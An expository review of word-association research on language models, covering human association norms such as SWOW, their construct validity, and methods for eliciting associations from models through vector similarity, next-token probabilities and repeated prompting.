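# Word-association tests on language models: what they measure and how far they can be compared with human norms

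## What a word-association test is and why it is given to language models

In a word-association test, a person sees or hears a word and answers with the first word or words that come to mind. Psychologists have used such tests since the nineteenth century, often to find out how people store the meanings of words. In the 2020s, researchers began giving the same task to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and comparing their answers with people's.

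When about 100 English speakers gave their first association to the word *beach*, 47% wrote *sand*, and the group produced 30 different words. Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, prompted three language models with the same word 100 times each. Mistral gave *sand* in 49% of its attempts and produced 17 different words. Llama gave *sand* in 31% and produced four different words, and Qwen gave *sand* every time.

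Here *beach* is the cue and *sand* is a response. The task is called free association because there is no list of answers to choose from. Association norms are published tables of how often a sample of people gave each response to each cue. The human figures for *beach* come from the Small World of Words (SWOW), the largest set of English norms, with over 12,000 cues.

The basic quantity in such a table is associative strength, the share of all responses to a cue that are one particular word:

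$$\text{strength}(c,r)=\frac{\text{number of times people answered } c \text{ with } r}{\text{number of all answers to } c}$$

The proportion of people who answered *beach* with *sand* is 0.47, which estimates the probability that another person from the same population would give that answer. People agree much more on some cues than on others. *Word association task responses prime associations in subsequent trials* (Playfoot and Burysek, 2024) gives two examples from SWOW. The most common response to *halt* was *stop*, given by 89.7% of people, while the most common response to *absolute* was *total*, given by only 12.1%.

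The percentage also depends on how responses are counted. SWOW participants can give three responses to each cue. If 60 out of 100 people include *sand* among their three, 60% of people gave it, but it makes up 20% of the 300 responses. The percentages for *beach* above count only first responses.

### From Galton to large norms

The English scientist Francis Galton described the first word-association experiments in *Psychometric Experiments* (1879), with himself as the only subject. He uncovered one word at a time from a list of 75, waited until about two ideas had occurred to him, stopped a chronograph and wrote the ideas down. Four passes through the list, about a month apart, gave him 505 ideas. Only 289 of these were different, and 29 came up on all four passes, which was far more repetition than he had expected. Many of the ideas were remembered scenes rather than words, and he assumed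 that another person's list would look very different.

In *A Study of Association in Insanity* (1910), Kent and Rosanoff read 100 words aloud to 1,000 people without mental illness, asked for single-word answers, and compiled a frequency table for each word. People agreed a good deal. For example, 800 of the 1,000 answered *dark* with *light*, *night*, *black*, *color*, *room*, *bright* or *gloomy*. Kent and Rosanoff had avoided words likely to call up personal experiences, which must account for some of the contrast with Galton. The "value" of a response, now called its associative strength, was the percentage of people who gave it, so *chair* in answer to *table* had a value of 26.7%. The study's purpose was clinical. On average, 6.8% of a healthy person's responses were given by nobody else in the group, whereas for many hospital patients the figure was above 50%.

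Later researchers used the tables as evidence about semantic memory, a person's stored knowledge of what words mean. The University of South Florida norms contain the answers of over 6,000 people to more than 5,000 cues, and *Modeling Abnormal Priming in Alzheimer's Patients with a Free Association Network* (2011) treats them as a proxy for the structure of that memory. Playfoot and Burysek explain that this use assumes words are nodes in a network, joined by links that vary in strength with a person's experience. In this model, reading a cue activates its node, activation spreads to the neighbouring nodes in proportion to the strength of each link, and the first word to come to mind is the one with the strongest link to the cue.

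A person's answer can be affected partly by what they were thinking about a moment earlier, although the test assumes that only the cue matters. Playfoot and Burysek tested this assumption with pairs of cues such as *parasol* and *acid*. People who had just answered *parasol* with *umbrella* were more likely to answer *acid* with *rain*, but the effect disappeared when other cues came in between.

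### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes text generation as a loop. The model computes the probabilities, and the software draws one token according to them and adds it to the end of the text. Drawing a token this way is called sampling. The model then computes new probabilities for the longer text.

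In an association test, the starting text, or prompt, contains the instructions and the cue. Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2024), in *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms*, asked models to write the first three words they associated with the cue, and included one worked example, *sea*, with the answers *water*, *beach* and *sun*. If a model's first answer to *beach* is *sand*, it computes its second answer from text that includes *sand*. Similarly, people who answer *sun* with *moon* are more likely to add *star* next.

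The software can make the draw more or less adventurous by means of a setting called temperature. For each possible token $w$ the model computes a score $s(w)$. The University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture gives the rule that turns scores into probabilities at temperature $T$:

$$P_T(w)=\frac{\exp(s(w)/T)}{\sum_{w'}\exp(s(w')/T)}$$

The probability of a token is proportional to exp(score/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose the model can choose between only two tokens, *sand* with a score of 2 and *sea* with a score of 1. It answers *sand* 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and 62% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the top-scoring token approaches 100%. The model itself is the same in every case, so a percentage such as Mistral's 49% is hard to interpret without knowing the temperature. Rodriguez and colleagues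 obtained that figure at temperature 1, their default, because it probably matches the setting in training and so reflects the probabilities the model learned.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and at that stage it can only continue a document. They then train it on instructions paired with suitable responses, a step called instruction tuning, after which it treats "write the first three words" as a request. The answers to an association test come from the tuned model, so they can reflect habits it acquired during tuning.

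Between prompt and answer, the text passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, or vector, for every token in the context, and this vector is called the token's hidden state at that layer. The eight models that Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) examined in *From Associations to Activations* have 28 to 42 layers and vectors of 3,072 to 5,120 numbers. Because the surrounding text affects the computation, *beach* has a different hidden state in a holiday advertisement than in a history of the Normandy landings.

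### Why researchers use the task

Rodriguez and colleagues give two reasons for counting answers over 100 repetitions instead of reading the probability of *sand* directly from the model. A word may consist of several tokens, in which case it has no single next-token probability, and the companies behind closed models do not make the full probabilities available. Repeated prompting avoids both problems because it needs only the model's text output.

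Closed models still limit what a researcher can do. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature a user requests, according to OpenRouter (2026), a service that gives access to many companies' models. A researcher can still collect a hundred answers from such a model, but cannot test how temperature affects them.

Before researchers prompted models with cues, they mostly looked for associations in the models' word vectors. Older language models stored one fixed vector for each word, and the angle between two vectors measured how closely the words were related. Abramski and colleagues explain that this has become harder because current models compute a new vector for every context, and reducing these to one vector per word can distort the similarities. The vectors of one model also don't line up with those of another, or with anything in a human mind. But a word-association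 test produces the same kind of data, a list of cues with a count for each response, whether the answers come from Llama or from students in Leuven.

That common form lets researchers draw on more than a century of methods and data. Abramski and colleagues place their work in "machine psychology", in which researchers run experiments designed for people on language models and draw inferences from the models' behaviour. They made the LLM World of Words (LWOW), a set of model answers to the SWOW cues, largely so that others could study social bias. If a model links *man* with *doctor* and *woman* with *nurse*, for example, researchers can compare its associations with human ones for the same cues. Human norms are also expanding beyond English. Aeschbach, Mata and colleagues (2026) published responses to 5,877 German cues in *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms*, and they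 list comparing people with machines as one use of such norms.

### Three claims and the evidence for each

The test's convenience does not guarantee that it measures what a researcher wants to know. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the property it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces the idea to tests of things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Construct validity is separate from reliability, which *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) defines as the consistency and precision of test scores. Qwen's hundred identical answers to *beach* are perfectly consistent, at least under that one prompt, but their consistency does not show what they measure.

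A study of model associations may conclude that a model gives certain answers under a certain prompt, that it represents concepts internally in a certain way, or that it organises concepts as people do. Papers move rather easily from one of these conclusions to another, though each requires different evidence.

Counting answers is enough to support a conclusion about a model's output, provided that the study reports the prompt, the model version and the temperature. The counts are still subject to sampling error. If the true probability is 0.47, an estimate from 100 draws has a standard error of about five percentage points, so Mistral's 49% and the human 47% may well reflect the same underlying probability. To generalize beyond one wording of the prompt, a study must also test other wordings.

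A language model's word associations may not reveal how it arranges its concepts, so conclusions about its internal representations require examining the model's internals. Schiekiera and colleagues describe the inference psychologists make about people: if two cues draw similar responses, the two concepts lie close together in the speaker's mind. Psychologists have to rely on behaviour for this because nobody can observe the meaning itself. With an open model, a researcher can collect the responses, extract the hidden states for the same words, and check whether cues with similar responses also have similar hidden states. Schiekiera and colleagues did this and found that the match depended on the task. It was considerably better when the model picked related words from a fixed list than when it associated freely, which is a reason for caution about any account of a model's internal organisation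 that relies on free associations alone.

Likeness to human thought is even harder to establish. If a model's answers resemble the human norms, that shows only that the outputs are similar. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, warn that people and models may give similar responses from different internal representations, since human concepts develop through sensory and social experience while a model's come from regularities in text. They ask for evidence that similar processes generate the responses and that the resulting scores relate to other measures in similar ways. The second requirement goes back to the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who held that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological net", a set of lawful relations among observable measures and theoretical properties.

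Human word-association norms can predict how people respond in other tasks. The German norms, for example, predict how quickly people recognise a string of letters as a word and how closely related they judge two words to be. A model's associations have to be tested separately. Using cues from three psychological theories, Zhang and Ma found that similarities derived from model associations carried information about how people had rated words for emotional tone and concreteness, but that human associations predicted those ratings better.

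## What human association norms measure

Most studies of model associations take their human answers from SWOW, so how people produced those answers limits what the comparisons can show.

### Collecting the answers

De Deyne, Navarro and colleagues (2019) gathered the data for *The "Small World of Words" English word association norms* between 2011 and 2018 through a website open to anyone fluent in English. Each of the 88,722 volunteers saw 14 to 18 cues, one at a time, and typed the first three words that each cue brought to mind. They could skip a cue they didn't know or stop after one or two responses. The instructions were to respond to the cue and not to their own previous answers.

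The researchers then removed people who often answered in phrases, kept giving the same responses to different cues, typed too few English words or knew too few of the cues. They corrected spelling and converted British forms to American ones, so that *colour* and *color* count as one word. Finally, they kept responses from exactly 100 people for each of about 12,200 cues.

The volunteers were 36 years old on average, and 62% were women. About 81% were native English speakers, and half of the sample was American. Among the 40% whose education the researchers recorded, 81% had at least a bachelor's degree.

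In the older *University of South Florida Word Association, Rhyme and Word Fragment Norms*, participants gave only one response to each cue. Nelson, McEvoy and Schreiber told the participants, mostly college students, to write the first word that was "meaningfully related or strongly associated" to the cue, such as *read* for *book*. SWOW's instructions do not require a meaningful relation, and De Deyne and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why names of people, films and books are more common in SWOW.

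Asking for only one response reveals little about weaker associations when a cue has a dominant answer. In SWOW, 85% of people answer *brewery* with *beer*. The South Florida norms have an average of 149 people per cue, so at the same rate only about 22 answers would be left for all other associations. SWOW asks for three responses, so a person who has already written *beer* has to give weaker associations next. SWOW's first responses contain about 65,000 different words, and all three responses together contain about 134,000.

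Some of the extra responses are reactions to the previous answer rather than to the cue. Of 100 people who saw *sun*, 25 wrote *moon* first, and 13 of those 25 wrote *star* second. Only one of the other 75 wrote *star* second. Part of the recorded link between *sun* and *star* is therefore a link between *moon* and *star*. De Deyne and colleagues found strong evidence of such chaining in about 1% of the combinations of cue, first response and second response that they tested, so the problem is modest overall.

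### How well the norms predict other behaviour

The norms can predict performance on tasks such as lexical decision, in which people decide as quickly as possible whether a string of letters is a word. People tend to recognise a word faster if it appears often as a response across all cues. The most frequent response in English is *money*.

For the German norms, Aeschbach and colleagues report correlations between .5 and .6 with decision times in every age group except first-graders, and describe the English results as comparable. Such correlations account for between a quarter and a third of the variation. In English, word frequency in film and television subtitles predicts decision times slightly better. But De Deyne and colleagues find that the norms still predict them after controlling for subtitle frequency, so the norms contain some information that the subtitle counts lack. The norms'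 advantage is clearer when the task involves meaning. When people judge whether a word is concrete or abstract, subtitle frequency adds almost nothing once the norms are taken into account.

The norms do better still at predicting how similar or related people consider two words to be. The simplest method compares the responses to two cues. If *p(r|a)* is the associative strength of response *r* to cue *a*, the similarity of cues *a* and *b* is the cosine of their response distributions:

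$$S(a,b)=\frac{\sum_r p(r|a)\,p(r|b)}{\sqrt{\sum_r p(r|a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_r p(r|b)^2}}$$

The result is 0 if the cues share no responses and 1 if their distributions are identical. One weakness is that *money* is a response to a great many cues, so sharing it says little. De Deyne and colleagues correct for this with positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI), which replaces each strength with

$$\text{PPMI}(r|c)=\max\left(0,\ \log_2\frac{p(r|c)}{p(r)}\right)$$

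where *p(r)* is the average strength of *r* over all cues. Suppose *money* makes up 10% of the responses to a cue and 1% of responses in general. Its weight is log₂(10), or about 3.3. If it made up only 1% of the responses to the cue, its weight would be zero.

Two words can also be related through intermediate words, even if they share no responses. To capture this, De Deyne and colleagues imagine a walker that moves from word to word along the associations. If *P* is the table of probabilities for one step, the total over paths of every length is

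$$G=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(\alpha P)^k=(I-\alpha P)^{-1}$$

The constant α is less than 1, so longer paths count for less. Two words are similar if the walker tends to reach the same words from both.

The table gives the correlations with human ratings for 5,202 word pairs that the sets of norms have in common.

| Norms | Shared responses | Shared responses, PPMI weights | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
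| South Florida | .45 | .65 | .77 |
| SWOW, first response only | .46 | .65 | .78 |
| SWOW, all three responses | .58 | .75 | .80 |

The second and third responses help a good deal when the method uses only shared responses, but they make little difference to the random walk, which can recover weak relations from indirect paths. On all 11,336 pairs, the random walk with all three responses reaches .81. It does worst, at .68, on ratings for which people had to judge only similarity and ignore mere relatedness, such as that between *coffee* and *cup*.

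These correlations are high for psychology, but they may be partly circular. De Deyne and colleagues discuss the objection that people may use some of the same mental processes to produce associations and to rate word pairs, in which case the norms would predict the ratings well without explaining either. They reply that shared processes do not guarantee good prediction, and point out that raw associative strength predicts the ratings rather poorly. This is a fair reply about prediction, but it does not settle what the norms measure.

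### Stored knowledge and the search for it

A response to a cue depends on what a person knows and on how they retrieve it. Aeschbach, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Measuring individual semantic networks*, wrote down a simple model of both parts in order to simulate people's answers. The probability of response *r* to cue *c* is

$$P(r|c)=\frac{w_{cr}^{10}\,f_r}{\sum_{r'}w_{cr'}^{10}\,f_{r'}}$$

where *w* is the strength of the stored relation between the two words and *f* is how common the response is in the language. They chose the exponents, 10 for *w* and 1 for *f*, because those values best reproduced the SWOW responses.

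Suppose one word's stored relation to the cue is 0.60 and another's is 0.56. If the words are equally common, the model gives the first about twice as often, since (0.60/0.56)¹⁰ is about 2. If the second word is twice as common, the model gives both about equally often, and anyone who saw only the counts would conclude that the two words were equally close to the cue.

Psychologists have argued over this problem in connection with a related task, in which people name as many animals as they can. People tend to name related animals, such as pets, in bursts, with pauses in between. In 2012 Hills, Jones and Todd compared this to an animal looking for food in scattered patches. Under the marginal value theorem from biology, the animal should leave a patch when its rate of finding food there drops below the average for the whole environment. The 141 people they tested seemed to follow a similar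 rule. The pause before the last animal in a burst was about as long as a person's average pause, and the pause before the next burst was longer. People who departed further from the rule named fewer animals.

Hills and colleagues concluded that people search a cluster of related words and then switch strategically to another. They modeled memory as a set of word vectors that a program called BEAGLE computed from text. A random walk over the same vectors did not reproduce the human pattern.

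Abbott, Austerweil and Griffiths (2015), in *Random Walks on Semantic Networks Can Resemble Optimal Foraging*, simulated a random walk on a network of 5,018 words from the South Florida norms. The walker started at *animal* and took 2,000 steps, following associations at random. They counted its first visit to each animal as a response and the number of steps since the previous response as the pause. They tried four versions, which differed in whether the walker was more likely to follow stronger associations and whether it sometimes jumped back to *animal*. All four reproduced the pauses that had looked like strategic switching, although the walker had no strategy.

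This happens because related animals lie close together in the association network. A walker tends to stay among the pets for a while because most of the links from one pet lead to another. Abbott and colleagues confirmed this with a simpler model that contained only the clusters, and it also produced the pattern. They concluded that a simple search through one structure can look just like a sophisticated search through another, so behaviour alone may not show which one people use.

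In *Hidden Processes in Structural Representations* (2015), Jones, Hills and Todd object to the choice of network, arguing that free association is itself a behaviour that needs explaining. When someone answers *dog* with *cat*, they have already searched their memory, so a network of such answers contains the results of that search. Naming animals is a similar task, so it is hardly surprising that free association predicts it. The authors call this a "Turk problem", after the eighteenth-century chess machine with a man hidden inside. They point out that a network built from people's animal lists could "predict" those same lists perfectly without explaining anything.

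As a fairer test, they proposed training two models of memory on the same text and trying both kinds of search on each. Later work has partly done this. *Simple Search Algorithms on Semantic Networks Learned from Language Use* (2016) reports that a random walk reproduces the pattern on a network of word meanings learned from language, without any free-association data. It also works on the vectors that Hills and colleagues used, once these are turned into an explicit network. This weakens the objection that the norms already contained the answer, though it does not show that people search at random. By contrast, Moore's *Optimal Foraging in Memory Retrieval* (2025), which tests search methods on modern word vectors, supports Hills and colleagues.

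Abbott and colleagues argue that different combinations of memory structure and search can produce the same behaviour, and Jones and colleagues argue that association norms already combine the two. Neither argument supports treating the norms as a direct measure of memory.

The same difficulty arises in research on Alzheimer's disease. In the early stages, seeing *lion* speeds up patients' recognition of *tiger* even more than it does in healthy people. Researchers disagree about whether patients have lost knowledge or have trouble reaching it. *Modeling Abnormal Priming in Alzheimer's Patients with a Free Association Network* reproduces the effect by gradually weakening the links in the South Florida network and deleting the weakest. As the weak links disappear, the surviving ones account for a larger share of the total, and closely related words at first become more similar. The paper takes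 this as support for the view that patients have trouble reaching their knowledge. But the simulation damages the network itself, so the result could also support the view that the knowledge is lost.

### A network that belongs to nobody

No participant in SWOW saw more than 18 of its 12,000 cues, or about 0.15%. The network combines thousands of small contributions, so it may contain paths that exist in nobody's mind. Suppose Americans answer *football* with *touchdown* and British people answer with *goal*. The combined network joins *touchdown* to *goal* through *football*, even if hardly anyone connects the two. Studies of language models replace the hundred people per cue with a hundred runs of one model, which is a different kind of sample.

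Mapping one person's associations takes a long time. Morais, Olsson and Schooler, in *Mapping the Structure of Semantic Memory* (2013), had individuals do association tasks for an hour a day over about six weeks. Each person's network had short paths between words and high clustering, and most words had few links while a minority had many. Networks that combine several people's responses show a similar distribution of links but miss other properties of the individual networks. Wulff, Aeschbach and colleagues (2022) collected 10,800 associations over several weeks from eight German speakers, four younger and four older. With so few people, it is hard to say how much individuals differ in general.

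Aeschbach, Mata and Wulff used their simulation to find out how much data a researcher would need. They created 250 artificial people, each with a slightly different network whose structure they knew exactly. They then generated each person's answers under 54 study designs, reconstructed the networks from those answers, and compared the reconstructions with the originals. Half of the designs used free association and half used ratings of how related two words were. The researchers also varied the number of cues (10, 100 or 1,000), how closely related the cues were, and the number of responses per cue (3, 30 or 300).

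The absolute measurements were inaccurate. With free association, measures such as average path length or degree of clustering came within 30% of the true value in only about 20% of cases. Across both tasks, errors ranged from almost 100% too low to 7,730% too high. One reason is that a person rarely gives the same responses to two cues, so the reconstructed links between cues are too weak.

Comparisons between people were more successful, provided everyone had done the same task with the same design. In about 38% of the free-association cases, the reconstructed values correlated at .5 or better with the true ones. Across both tasks, designs with three responses per cue, the number SWOW collects from each person, reached that level 25% of the time, and designs with 300 reached it 68% of the time.

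Aeschbach and colleagues conclude that comparing networks from studies with different designs may be meaningless. A human network and a model's network could likewise differ only because one study used more cues or collected more responses. The simulation is limited because it takes the artificial people's networks from word vectors and assumes that everyone retrieves words in the same way. Real people probably also differ in how they retrieve words, which would make their networks even harder to recover.

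### Ambiguous cues and different people

Participants see each cue without a sentence to show which meaning is intended. One person may read *bank* as a place for money and another as the side of a river. The norms then combine answers to two different concepts, so a wide spread of responses may reflect the word's ambiguity more than any disagreement about its meaning.

Durstewitz (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, tested whether people agree more about concrete things than about abstract ones, controlling for the ambiguity of the cue words. For 7,619 SWOW cues, he turned each person's three responses into a sentence, converted the sentence into a vector, and measured how far apart people's vectors were. He measured ambiguity by the number of meanings that WordNet, a lexical database, lists for each cue. People agreed more about concrete concepts, but the correlation was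 only .17.

Some answers appear only once in the entire dataset. In SWOW, these make up 52% of the different words given as first responses, but only 2.8% of all first responses. Researchers sometimes remove such answers from other norms, but De Deyne and colleagues kept them because they regard rare answers as a normal part of how people use words. Keeping them barely affects the strongest associations, but greatly increases any count of the different words people produce.

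Associations also vary with age and place. Durstewitz found that people closer in age gave more similar responses to 10 out of 25 social and economic cues, including *education* and *society*. People living at similar distances from the equator gave more similar responses to 6 out of 25 cues about climate and ecology, such as *hail*. Chance alone would produce about one such result in each set of 25, so these patterns are probably real, but the correlations were never much above .20. Earlier studies reviewed by Aeschbach, Mata and Wulff found that older adults' networks were less connected and less clustered than younger adults'. This difference could come from what older people know or from how they retrieve it.

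Word-association networks have a similar overall shape across languages. Aeschbach and colleagues compared the German norms with Dutch, English, Spanish and Chinese ones, using the same number of cues in each language and 55 people per cue. On each of four measures, including the number of links and the average path length, every language came within 24% of the highest value. The most common responses also overlapped, with words for *money* and *water* near the top in all five languages. But networks can have the same shape while linking different words, and the volunteers in both the German and English projects were highly educated and mostly women. The results are therefore better evidence that the method gives stable measurements than that speakers of different languages think alike.

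Even within one language, a person's associations are a limited guide to their attitudes and actions. Durstewitz cites earlier research in which free association correlated only moderately with people's self-reports and behavior. For example, someone who answers *risk* with *danger* may still describe themselves as a risk-taker and take risks.

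## Three ways to get associations out of a language model

Researchers obtain a model's associations in three ways. They find the words whose vectors are closest to the cue's, read the probabilities the model assigns to the next token, or prompt the model many times and count its answers. The same model can give quite different associations depending on the method.

### Nearest words in a vector space

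The oldest method uses a table of word vectors. The researcher compares the cue's vector with every other vector in the table and takes the most similar words as the associations. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, the same calculation that gives the similarity of two cues' response distributions. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For the vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2), it is (2×1 + 1×2)/(√5×√5), or 0.8.

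The cosine between *a* and *b* is the same in either order, so it cannot show that an association is stronger in one direction, as human associations often are. In the South Florida norms, 69% of people answered *canary* with *bird*, but only 6% answered *bird* with *canary*, according to *A Human Word Association based model for topic detection in social networks* (2023). Some pairs, such as *good* and *bad*, are balanced. However, *Evaluating Vector-Space Models of Word Representation* (Nematzadeh, Meylan and Griffiths, 2017) cites an earlier finding that for more than 85% of the pairs in these norms, the association is at least ten times as strong in one direction as in the other.

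A ranking of neighbours can still be lopsided. *Bird* may be the closest word to *canary* while *canary* is only the fortieth closest to *bird*, because so many other birds are closer. One way to use this is to turn the similarities into probabilities, as Nematzadeh and colleagues did:

$$P(b|a)=\frac{\exp(a\cdot b)}{Z(a)},\qquad Z(a)=\sum_{w}\exp(a\cdot w)$$

Here *a·b* multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. The result is the same in both directions, so any asymmetry has to come from *Z*, the total over all words. If *bird* is similar to many words, its total is large and each associate gets a small share. The predicted asymmetry is then

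$$\frac{P(\textit{bird}\,|\,\textit{canary})}{P(\textit{canary}\,|\,\textit{bird})}=\frac{Z(\textit{bird})}{Z(\textit{canary})}$$

The human ratio is 69/6, or 11.5. But each word has only one *Z*, which has to account for the asymmetry of every pair the word belongs to.

Nematzadeh and colleagues compared the predicted asymmetries with the human ones for 7,096 pairs. They used vectors from word2vec and GloVe, two programs that compute one fixed vector per word from a large body of text. The rank correlation never exceeded .20 for word2vec and reached .48 for GloVe. A topic model, which describes a word by its probability under each of a set of topics, reached .49 after training on about 8 million tokens, while the best GloVe vectors were trained on 6 billion.

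Geometry also limits how weakly two words can be associated when both are close to a third. People associate *asteroid* with *belt* and *belt* with *buckle*, but hardly ever *asteroid* with *buckle*. If the vectors for *asteroid* and *buckle* are each 30° from the vector for *belt* (a cosine of 0.87), they can be at most 60° apart, so their cosine must be at least 0.5. When the first two links were strong, the word2vec and GloVe vectors never produced the near-zero third link common in the human data, even with probabilities in place of cosines. The topic model did, since *belt* can be probable under both a topic about space and one about clothes.

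Vectors that change with the context might avoid both restrictions. Rodriguez and Merlo (2020), in *Word associations and the distance properties of context-aware word embeddings*, tested this with BERT, a 2018 model that computes a word's vector using the words on both sides of it. They put pairs of countries into sentences such as "North Korea is similar to China", in both orders, and computed the cosine between the two countries' vectors each time. People prefer the version with the more prominent country second. With "is similar to", BERT's cosine was higher in that order for 16 of 21 pairs. With "is essentially", it was higher for only 12, barely better than chance.

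Ordinary words did not follow the human pattern. For 652 pairs of a general and a specific term, such as *animal* and *dog*, the average cosine was slightly higher when the general term came first (.452 against .443 with "is similar to"). That favours "an animal is similar to a dog", which Rodriguez and Merlo, relying on their own intuition, find less natural than the reverse. They conclude that BERT's similarities are asymmetric, but in different ways from human associations.

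They are more positive about groups of three words. When they counted two words as linked only if the cosine between them was high, BERT matched the norms well on which groups lack the third link. However, only 263 of the 12,664 groups have that link in the norms, so a threshold strict enough to reject most links will match the norms almost automatically.

The sentence method also requires the researcher to supply both words, so it cannot produce an association from a cue alone. To find associations for a single cue, Rodriguez and Merlo went back to the fixed vectors in BERT's vocabulary. The most common human response was the cue's nearest neighbour for 13% of cues and among the nearest five for 62%. Many neighbours were other forms of the cue. The five nearest to *rise* were *rises*, *risen*, *rising*, *Rise* and *rose*, whereas people answered *lift*, *fall*, *stand*, *wake* and *shine*.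 Merging the forms of each word raised the two figures to 24% and 70%.

### Next-token probabilities

A researcher who can see a model's next-token probabilities can measure associations directly, without sampling answers and counting them. The input is a text that stops where the answer should begin, such as "The first word that comes to mind for *beach* is", and the output is the full list of tokens with their probabilities. This measure has a direction, because the probability of *bird* given *canary* can differ from the probability of *canary* given *bird*. It also includes rare associations that sampling can miss. A word with a probability of 0.1% has about a 90% chance of never appearing in 100 sampled answers.

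The difficulty is that the list contains tokens, and many tokens are not words. Xiao, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Human-likeness of LLMs in the Mental Lexicon*, tried this method before collecting their main data, and found that many of the most probable outputs were fragments such as "un" and "ther". The second could be the start of *therapy*, *thermal* or *thermometer*. If the model splits *therapy* into "ther" and "apy", its probability after cue *c* is

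$$P(\textit{therapy}|c)=P(\text{ther}|c)\times P(\text{apy}|c,\text{ther})$$

If a word's first fragment has a probability of 10% and its second fragment then has 30%, the whole word gets 3%. The researcher has to run the model again for every fragment that might become a word, and even for complete words, since *sun* may turn into *sunflower*. The researcher also has to decide whether *Sand* and *sand* count as one answer. Xiao and colleagues chose prompting instead, partly because rebuilding whole words would have required too many assumptions.

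Constrained sampling is one way to avoid fragments. The software blocks every token that cannot lead to an acceptable answer and divides the probability among the remaining ones. Yao and colleagues (2022) used this idea in their method *WordTies*, which draws associated words from a language model with the cue as input. The results can therefore be asymmetric, and they overlapped with human associations more than those of earlier methods did. But the new probabilities describe what the model would answer if it had to choose an acceptable word, which may not be what it would normally answer. If the acceptable answers had a combined probability of only 20%, blocking everything else multiplies the probability of each by five.

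The probabilities also depend on the text before the answer. Given only the word *beach*, a model may well continue with a comma or *is*, because sentences often continue that way. The researcher therefore has to write a prompt that makes an association the natural continuation.

### Repeated prompting

Xiao and colleagues prompted GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 with 12,281 SWOW cues. Each model completed 1,061,729 trials, one for every trial by a native English speaker in the human data.

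In their prompt, they described the task as a game of word associations. They asked the model for the first word that came to mind on reading the cue, then a second and a third, and told it to write "unknown word" if it didn't know the cue. In their sample exchange, the answers to *although* are *but*, *however* and *yet*. They dropped any answers after the third, removed repeats, and then ran the SWOW project's cleaning program on the rest.

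The results depend on several choices in writing such a prompt, starting with the wording. Song, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Which Model Mimics Human Mental Lexicon Better?*, gave models three words at a time and asked which pair was most closely associated. DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the most common human choice on 50.5% of 200 items when given short instructions, and on 75% when given longer instructions and three worked examples. GPT-4.1 improved less, from 62% to 67.5%. Because the wording and the examples changed together, the experiment doesn't show which made the difference.

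An example in a prompt shows the model both the format of an answer and what kind of answer to give. The single example in the LWOW prompt, *sea*, comes with three nouns that all belong to the same scene. Song and colleagues took some of their examples from human norms. For *poison*, the list begins with *death*, *Ivy*, *kill* and *apple*, which are not the words a thesaurus would suggest. If a model then gives more humanlike answers, some of the likeness comes from the prompt. The longer prompt had little effect when models listed associations for a single cue. It changed the share of cues for which the top answer matched the human one by between −0.5 and +2.5 percentage points.

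The number of responses requested also affects the data. Qwen's hundred single answers to *beach* were all *sand*. If the prompt had asked for three different words each time, the model would have produced at least three associations. Song and colleagues asked for thirty words in order of strength. One such list gives a ranking but no percentages, so it doesn't show how much stronger the association with *sand* is than with *sea*. The later words on the list also depend on the earlier ones.

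Some prompts give the model a persona. Xiao and colleagues described a real SWOW participant in each trial, for example a 33-year-old woman who grew up in Australia. They then checked whether the personas reproduced differences between groups of people. Among humans, people with a bachelor's degree gave more varied answers than people who had only finished high school. The difference was about 0.31 bits of association entropy, which measures how varied the answers to a cue are. For GPT-4o the difference was 0.05 bits, and for Llama there was no reliable difference. The models may be unable to imitate such groups, or two or three sentences of description may be too little to go on. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier research in which personas of this kind usually explained less than 10% of the variation in people's answers to subjective language tasks.

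Finally, the researcher decides whether to start a new chat for every cue. Xiao and colleagues did, which prevented one cue from influencing the answer to the next. The human procedure does not prevent this, because each person answers several cues in a row.

*Word Synchronization Challenge* (Cazalets and Dambre, 2025) shows how strongly earlier words can guide a model when they stay in the prompt. In its game, two models each name a word and are then shown the other's word. They repeat this, never reusing a word, until both name the same one. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo succeeded in all 20 games, after 3.35 rounds on average. The goal of the game was agreement, so it does not measure how much one cue would influence the response to the next in an ordinary association test.

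Cazalets and Dambre also conclude that the models balance both players' previous words, because each new word was closer to the average of the two than to the other player's word. For GPT-4 Turbo, the distance was 0.449 to the average and 0.513 to the other player's word. But if three points are equally far apart, the distance from each one to the midpoint of the other two is √3/2 times the distance between any two points. This would reduce 0.513 to 0.444, so the measured distances are no evidence of a strategy.

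### Whether a prompt measures the right thing

Hu and Levy (2023) raise a more basic objection in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. To answer a question about language, a model must interpret the question as well as draw on what it has learned. They call this metalinguistic judgement, a separate ability from the linguistic knowledge reflected in the model's probabilities. In their experiments, models did worse on such judgements than on measures taken directly from the probabilities, and the results became less consistent as the prompts moved further from direct measurement.

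Hu and Levy therefore argue that a failure under prompting does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge. A prompted model that never answers *canary* with *bird* may still have learned the connection. They also regret that closed models limit access to the probabilities needed to check this.

The objection is stronger against prompts that require a judgement about language, such as ranking thirty words by how strongly they are associated with a cue. It is weaker when the model is prompted for the first word that comes to mind, because producing an association is closer to ordinary text generation.

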